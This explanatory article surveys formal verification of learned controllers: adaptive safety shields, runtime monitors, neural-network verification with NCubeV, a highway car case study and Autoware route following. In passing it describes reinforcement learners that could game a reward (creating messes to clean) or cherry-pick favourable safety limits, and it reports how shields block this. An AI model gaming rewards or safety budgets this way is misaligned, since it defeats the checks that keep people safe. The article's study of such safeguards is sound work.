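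Suppose the small train's brakes slow it at either 1 m/s² or 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s it has to allow 400 m for stopping, the distance it would need with the weaker brakes. After braking for one second, it is moving at 19 m/s. With the weaker brakes it would be moving at 19.5 m/s, which rules out the weak-brake candidate. The train now has to allow only 180.5 m instead of 361 m.

While many candidates remain, few actions may be safe for all of them. One version of the algorithm therefore favours actions that will eliminate a candidate. Fulton and Platzer also defined updates that change a model's equations, control rules and proof together, so engineers can add candidates without starting each proof from scratch. The theorem does not apply if no candidate is accurate.

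### Learning from images

A cruise-control simulator can give the controller the positions of both cars, but a real car has to work them out from sensors. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues addressed this problem for cameras. They did the work outside Platzer's group, at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, but used dL, KeYmaera X and the controller monitors from 2018.

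Hunt and colleagues' system first trains an object detector to locate the objects that matter for safety, using artificial scenes assembled from one picture of each object and one background. The controller monitor checks actions using the detected positions, while the learner sees the whole image and can use anything in it to earn reward. If the monitor rejects an action, the system substitutes a random action that the monitor accepts. They proved that training stays safe if the model is accurate, a safe action is always available and the detector's position error never exceeds a known limit. They also proved that a learner that would otherwise have found the best policy finds the best safe policy.

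Across the four simulated tasks in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, an ordinary learner took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while a learner restricted by a monitor took none. The restricted learner earned far more reward on cruise control, 967 against 529, and a similar amount on the other tasks. In one task, the learner earned reward for cleaning up messes and could create more of them by driving into an obstacle. The monitor blocked these collisions because it restricts actions regardless of reward.

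Hunt and colleagues assume a limit on the detector's error. This is a strong assumption on a real road, where a detector can miss a pedestrian altogether, although they call their assumptions mild. Their scenes were simple enough for a small detector.

### A shield that finds out how good the brakes are

A list of candidate models suits a train whose brakes are either good or bad, but real brakes can have any effectiveness in between, and with noisy sensors one odd reading doesn't rule out a model. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Jonathan Laurent (2025) address both problems with an adaptive shield, a layer between the learner and the machine that checks every action and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback. The shield starts out assuming the worst brakes, as a fixed shield always must, and allows more actions as it gathers measurements.

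In their train example, the learner requests an acceleration u, and the train actually accelerates at θu + φ. Here θ is how effective the controls are, and φ is a constant push, from a steady slope for instance. The shield knows neither value, but it has limits for both: θ lies between θlow and θhigh, and φ is at most φhigh. For a request to accelerate, its test is:

```
guaranteed braking       b = θlow·B − φhigh
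strongest acceleration   g = θhigh·u + φhigh
allow u if               x + vT + gT²/2 + (v + gT)²/(2b) ≤ e
```

This is the small train's test with the worst values the limits permit. With a nominal braking rate of 1 m/s², no push and a guaranteed effectiveness of 0.5, a train moving at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop. If the shield can raise the guarantee to 0.8, the train needs only 250 m and can keep its speed for another 150 m.

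One safety proof covers every value of the limits, so no theorem prover has to run on the train. The shield replaces a limit only with a tighter one. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter limits never make the invariant harder to satisfy, because otherwise a new measurement could leave a state that had counted as safe with no safe action. The train meets this requirement because a higher guaranteed braking rate only shortens its braking distance.

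The unknown can also vary from place to place, as the slope of a track does. The designer then has to supply a limit on how fast it varies. In one of the simulated railways, the slope's effect on acceleration could change by at most 0.0025 m/s² per metre, so a measurement taken 100 m back was uncertain by an extra 0.25 m/s².

### Noisy measurements and a safety budget

Suppose the shield measures the train's deceleration under full braking, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and gets a single reading of 0.93. To obtain a lower limit on the effectiveness that is wrong with a probability of at most one in ten million, it has to subtract 5.2 standard deviations, which leaves 0.41. That is below the 0.5 it started with, so it keeps the 0.5. The average of 16 independent readings has only a quarter of the noise. If that average is 0.93, the shield subtracts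 0.13 to get 0.80, and the stopping distance falls from 400 m to 250 m.

Each new limit still has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a long journey. The shield therefore has a safety budget, which caps the total probability of a wrong limit, and each update uses part of it. When none is left, the shield stops updating and keeps its current limits, which remain valid for any length of time. The theorem states that if the environment fits the model and the initial limits are true, the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

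The learner can learn how to use the budget: when to combine measurements, which ones to use and how much risk to take on each new limit. It has to make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could look at 20 limits, based on separate readings and each wrong with a probability of 5%, and keep the most favorable one. That limit would be wrong with a probability of 64%, because a single badly wrong reading among the 20 is enough to make it wrong. Feng and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the one that worked.

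The learner may therefore use the time and place of a train's measurement, but not its value. The shield also uses each measurement in only one control cycle. An overly optimistic reading makes the shield allow more actions, which affects what the train does next, so the learner could otherwise infer the reading from the train's behavior and choose to reuse it.

When training consists of many separate episodes, such as runs on different tracks, the shield gets a fresh budget for each one. With a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, the chance of a safety failure anywhere in 100,000 episodes is at most 100,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 1%. At ten million episodes the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. A railway with that many journeys would need a smaller budget, but the margin grows only slightly, from 5.2 standard deviations to 6.0 for a limit that is wrong with a probability of at most one in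 a billion.

### What happened in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared three learners: one without a shield, one with a fixed shield and one with an adaptive shield. All three received similar estimates of the unknown quantities, but the fixed shield restricted how its learner could act on them. The table gives averages over three training runs. The return is the total reward per episode after training.

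| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on changing tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on changing tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

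Neither shielded learner crashed during or after training. The unshielded learner still crashed after training in four of the five settings, most often in the aircraft task, where it averaged 25 crashes in 10,000 steps.

Safety did reduce returns on the single hilly track, where the adaptive learner earned about 16% less than the unshielded one. In the last two train and aircraft comparisons (9.5 against 9.1 and 6.7 against 6.6), the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The returns also understate how serious a crash is. On the hilly track, overshooting the station lost 10 points and a successful stop earned 10, so one successful stop offset one overshoot, which no railway would accept.

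The river task shows the limits of a fixed shield most clearly. The robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from within 5 m with its lamp on. Under the fixed shield, the robot can never become certain enough to cross, so it loses 0.1 on each of 50 steps and ends with a total reward of −5.0. With the adaptive shield, it learns to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge.

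The aircraft task is a variant of ACAS X in which the intruder may or may not be cooperating. If it cooperates, a gentler manoeuvre is enough. There are two independent signs of cooperation, a radio call and an analysis of the intruder's path, and each wrongly indicates cooperation with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Relying on either one alone would exceed the limit of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, so the shield can rely on them when they agree.

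Learning how to use the budget had mixed results. With the accurate sensor, a simple rule that used all new measurements at every step earned 9.6, more than the learned strategy's 9.1. With the noisy sensor, the learned strategy earned 9.1, more than the 8.7 earned by the best simple rule, which waited 20 steps between updates. On the hilly track, the adaptive shield did no better than the fixed one when it used a cruder formula for the noise.

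Feng and colleagues also tried much larger budgets. With a budget of 10% per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times on average during training. This is within the theorem's limit, which was at least 400 failures because training lasted at least 4,000 episodes. With budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less, no crashes occurred in any task.

The shields added between 2.5% and 14.3% to training time, even though the researchers wrote them in unoptimised Python. The shields also required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of these by itself or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

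These results all come from simulations that Feng and colleagues built to satisfy the model's assumptions. The simulated sensor noise, for example, follows the shield's assumed distribution. The absence of crashes therefore confirms that the theorem and the software work as intended, but not that a real train would meet the same conditions. Averaging reduces independent random errors, but if a sensor always reads 0.1 too high, the average will also be 0.1 too high, however many readings the shield uses. In the braking example, the shield would calculate that the effectiveness is at least 0.8 when it might be 0.7. It would let the train travel at 20 m/s with 250 m to go, although stopping would take 286 m. The adaptive shield has no model monitor that could raise an alarm.

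## A neural network driving on a highway

A shield must check a learned controller for as long as the machine runs. The alternative is to prove beforehand that the controller never picks an unsafe action. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried both approaches on a simulated car.

The task was the 2025 case study of ABZ, a conference on formal methods. A car drives along a single straight lane in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator, and must not hit other cars. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the car. The network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It outputs one number each for braking, idling (keeping the current speed) and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest number.

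### When it is safe to follow

The worst thing the car ahead can do is brake as hard as possible until it stops. The following car is safe if it could still stop behind it. Let v be the following car's speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The following car can always brake at a rate of at least b, the car ahead brakes at B at most, L is the length of a car, and T is the longest time between two decisions. The gap runs from front bumper to front bumper, so it must never fall below L. The rule is:

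```
brake                   gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + L
accelerate at rate a    gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + L + (a/b + 1)(vT + aT²/2)
```

Idling is the case a = 0. The last term covers the distance the car travels before its next decision and the extra braking distance if it has sped up. A simpler test applies to a car that would stop before its next decision. The rule compares only the cars' stopping points, but the cars can't collide before they stop either. Since the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the follower, the gap never falls below the smaller of its current and final values.

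Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s, both brake at 5 m/s², cars are 5 m long and the network chooses an action once a second. The stopping distances are 90 m and 62.5 m, so braking is safe if the gap is more than 90 − 62.5 + 5 = 32.5 m. Idling for a second adds 30 m, so it needs a gap of more than 62.5 m. Accelerating at 5 m/s² for a second needs more than 97.5 m. At 50 m the rule therefore does not allow idling or accelerating, and the car has to brake.

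Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The proof allows the car ahead to change its acceleration at any moment, and the follower's reaction time and braking force to vary within their limits. The loop invariant is almost the same as the rule, but with T replaced by the time left until the next decision. A second theorem covers the case where the controlled car accelerates to escape a car approaching from behind. The experiments with the network use only the rule for following the car ahead.

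### Overriding the network or restricting its choice

The simplest way to use the formula that ModelPlex derives from the proved rule is to check each action the network chooses and brake instead if the action fails the check. VeriPhy, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), does this with machine code that comes with its own proof.

VeriPhy runs the formula on 32-bit integers by storing each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, rounded outwards so that the true value always lies between them. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If rounding leaves the required gap somewhere between 62.4 and 62.6 m and the actual gap is 62.5 m, the result is unknown, and VeriPhy brakes. CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, translates the checks into code for ordinary processors.

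Bohrer and colleagues have to trust, without proof, the sensor and motor drivers, the solvers for real arithmetic, and the isolation that keeps the untrusted controller from overwriting the checker's memory. They tested VeriPhy on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, VeriPhy took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. If the surroundings stop matching the model, VeriPhy raises an alarm and hands control to recovery code that has no guarantee.

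Always braking wastes some of what the network has learned. At a gap of 70 m, the network might rate accelerating highest and idling second. The rule rejects accelerating but allows idling, so braking is unnecessary. Justified speculative control, the shield from 2018, would idle because it takes the allowed action that the network rates highest. In the highway experiments, the shield idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the override never idled.

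### Proving the network itself

Both safeguards treat the network as a black box. VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applies the same formula to the network before anyone uses it:

1. An engineer takes the loop invariant and the controller monitor from an existing safety proof.
2. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network picks an action that the monitor rejects.
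3. If no such state exists, the envelope's safety theorem also holds for the network.

The last step uses the same induction as the train proof, because every action that passes the monitor preserves the invariant. For the speeds above, the verifier must prove that the network gives braking the highest number at every gap between 32.5 and 62.5 m. It must do the same for every other combination of speeds.

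Ordinary network verifiers can't be used for this question, because they accept only linear conditions and the car-following rule contains squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote NCubeV. It works on networks whose neurons pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear on each of many small regions of its input space. NCubeV encloses the curves in the rule between straight lines and gives the simplified problem to an existing verifier. It then checks the exact rule wherever that verifier reports a possible violation. This check is feasible because the network is a single linear function in that region, which leaves a handful of inputs to consider instead of hundreds of neurons.

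NCubeV produces either a proof or a complete list of counterexample regions, which are sets of inputs where the network breaks the rule. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the largest networks in the 2024 experiments had 270 neurons.

Teuber and colleagues tried it on three kinds of controller:

- **Cruise control.** One network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. After two rounds of extra training that often started in the counterexample regions, NCubeV proved it safe except at distances below 8 cm, where an emergency brake can take over.
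- **Aircraft.** Other researchers had trained neural networks to replace the ACAS X table, with a separate network for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, NCubeV proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advisories. It found thousands of counterexample regions in each of the other six. In one, the pilot is already climbing when the network tells her to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Even the two proved networks had counterexamples once the intruder could climb or descend.
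- **An airship in gusty wind.** The network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. They cause crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

### Reachability tools and general theorem provers

Most tools that check a network together with the machine it controls are reachability tools, which cover only a fixed stretch of time. Teuber and colleagues tried four of them on the cruise-control problem with the retrained network, using only 0.009% of the states that NCubeV had covered. Three reached no verdict. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove safety for all the states and for unlimited time.

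That comparison leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope, which NCubeV needs and reachability tools don't. Reachability tools are the natural choice when nobody knows an envelope or when a manoeuvre lasts only seconds. They also follow the motion that the network's actions cause, whereas NCubeV reports every rule violation, including those that would never lead to a crash.

Teuber and colleagues also tried to get an unlimited guarantee from NNV by checking whether any single step could take the car out of the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, which are the most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV then reported that the original cruise-control network was safe, even though it was known to cause crashes.

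In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X proves one half of the argument and NCubeV the other, but people join the halves on paper, so no program checks that both are about the same condition. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, who include Teuber, describe this weakness in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). They address it with Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the condition on the network once. Vehicle sends the condition to a network verifier and exports it to any of four general theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

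They used all four to prove that a car with a neural controller stays on the road in a crosswind. They also used Rocq to prove that a network dosing an antibiotic never pushes the modelled concentration in a patient's blood above a set limit. The theorem provers still accept the network verifier's answer without checking it. The highway network would not yet work with this system, because verifiers for nonlinear conditions, such as NCubeV, don't support the file format that Vehicle requires.

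### What verification found on the highway

Prebet and colleagues trained a network in highway-env and checked it with NCubeV, which found 14,917 counterexample regions. They ran the simulator from a representative input in each region, once with normal traffic and once with the car ahead braking hard, to see whether breaking the rule led to a crash.

They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in harder conditions. At least 80% of its training runs began in states that satisfied the invariant, and in every control cycle there was a 15% chance that another car would start an emergency stop.

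| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs, car ahead braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, car ahead braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network does very well in the first row and very badly in the last because the 1,000 test runs started from randomly drawn situations, while the runs in the last row started exactly where NCubeV had found a mistake. A thousand runs without a crash suggest that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, but only for situations drawn in the same way, and the simulator draws from a small part of those the specification allows. The number of regions is also a poor measure of how dangerous a network is, because regions differ in size and NCubeV checked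 the first network with one other car but the retrained one with up to four.

When the car ahead braked hard, either the override or the shield alone reduced the first network's crashes from 99.6% of runs to none and raised its average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. The retrained network earned 16.1 without any safeguard, so by this measure adding a simple check to the unsafe network worked slightly better than improving its training.

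### A simulator that does not match its specification

Some of the trouble came from the simulator. The case study's written specification had three actions, but the networks supplied with it adjusted a target speed instead, and separate software brought the car to that speed. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, and the car still sped up. A proof that braking is safe doesn't apply to such a command, so Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained their own networks.

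The other cars in highway-env follow a model designed to study traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The car it drove in training also always had full-strength brakes, although the specification allows weaker ones.

Some crashes happened even when the controlled car braked fully from a state the theorem counts as safe, 181 in normal traffic and 40 with the car ahead braking hard. The simulator's arithmetic caused them. If a simulator moves each car at its old speed for a tenth of a second before updating the speed, a car braking from 30 m/s takes 91.5 m to stop instead of 90 m, and one braking from 25 m/s takes 63.75 m instead of 62.5 m. The safe gap grows from 32.5 to 32.75 m, so two cars 32.6 m apart collide in the simulator although the real motion would keep them apart. With steps of a hundredth of a second, they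 don't collide. The network still made real mistakes in almost all of these cases, because its own action caused a crash even with the finer steps.

The mismatch also weakened the shield. Cars in highway-env deviated from the model so often that the usual model monitor would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues replaced the monitor with a looser check that tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant, and they widened the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

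This kept the shield working, but the looser check can miss errors in the model. If the brakes delivered 4 m/s² instead of 5, a full model monitor would detect the difference the first time the car braked, even on an empty road. The looser check would still accept a 40 m gap as safe at the speeds in the example, although the car would now need 55 m. Prebet and colleagues call the avoided crashes provable, which is right for their model. The simulator's cars don't follow that model, so the absence of crashes there is a test result from 1,000 runs.

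They mostly blame the simulator, arguing that the written specification supports their model. They acknowledge that a model can also be wrong, and that many projects have no written specification to check it against.

### Autoware

Highway-env is a research simulator with very simple cars. Autoware is an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. In October 2026, Daisuke Ishii of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, a study of the part of Autoware that follows a planned route. This part uses conventional steering and speed control, with no neural network. Ishii adapted a dL model of a ground robot by Bohrer, Platzer and others.

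The route consists of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that the modeled vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc leading to the waypoint, and that its speed is within the permitted range if it reaches the waypoint. Ishii also proved that the vehicle can always reach the waypoint, provided it is moving and the waypoint lies ahead.

The actual software is too complicated for such a proof, so Ishii recorded what it did and checked afterwards whether it had met the model's conditions. He ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has more detailed physics, and cut the recordings into stretches that each lead to one waypoint. These are the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed:

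| | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

These values stayed at zero for every tolerance Ishii tried. He takes this as confirmation that the monitoring is sound, meaning that a vehicle that meets the conditions reaches its waypoint. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that some sequence of control actions leads to the waypoint, and Autoware might produce a different one.

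Between 16% and 23% of the stretches fell outside the verified model, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and Ishii couldn't determine the exact cause of the AWSIM failures. The monitor only analysed recordings, though Ishii considers it fast enough to run during a drive. His proof covers only how well the vehicle follows its route, and he leaves collision avoidance to future work.
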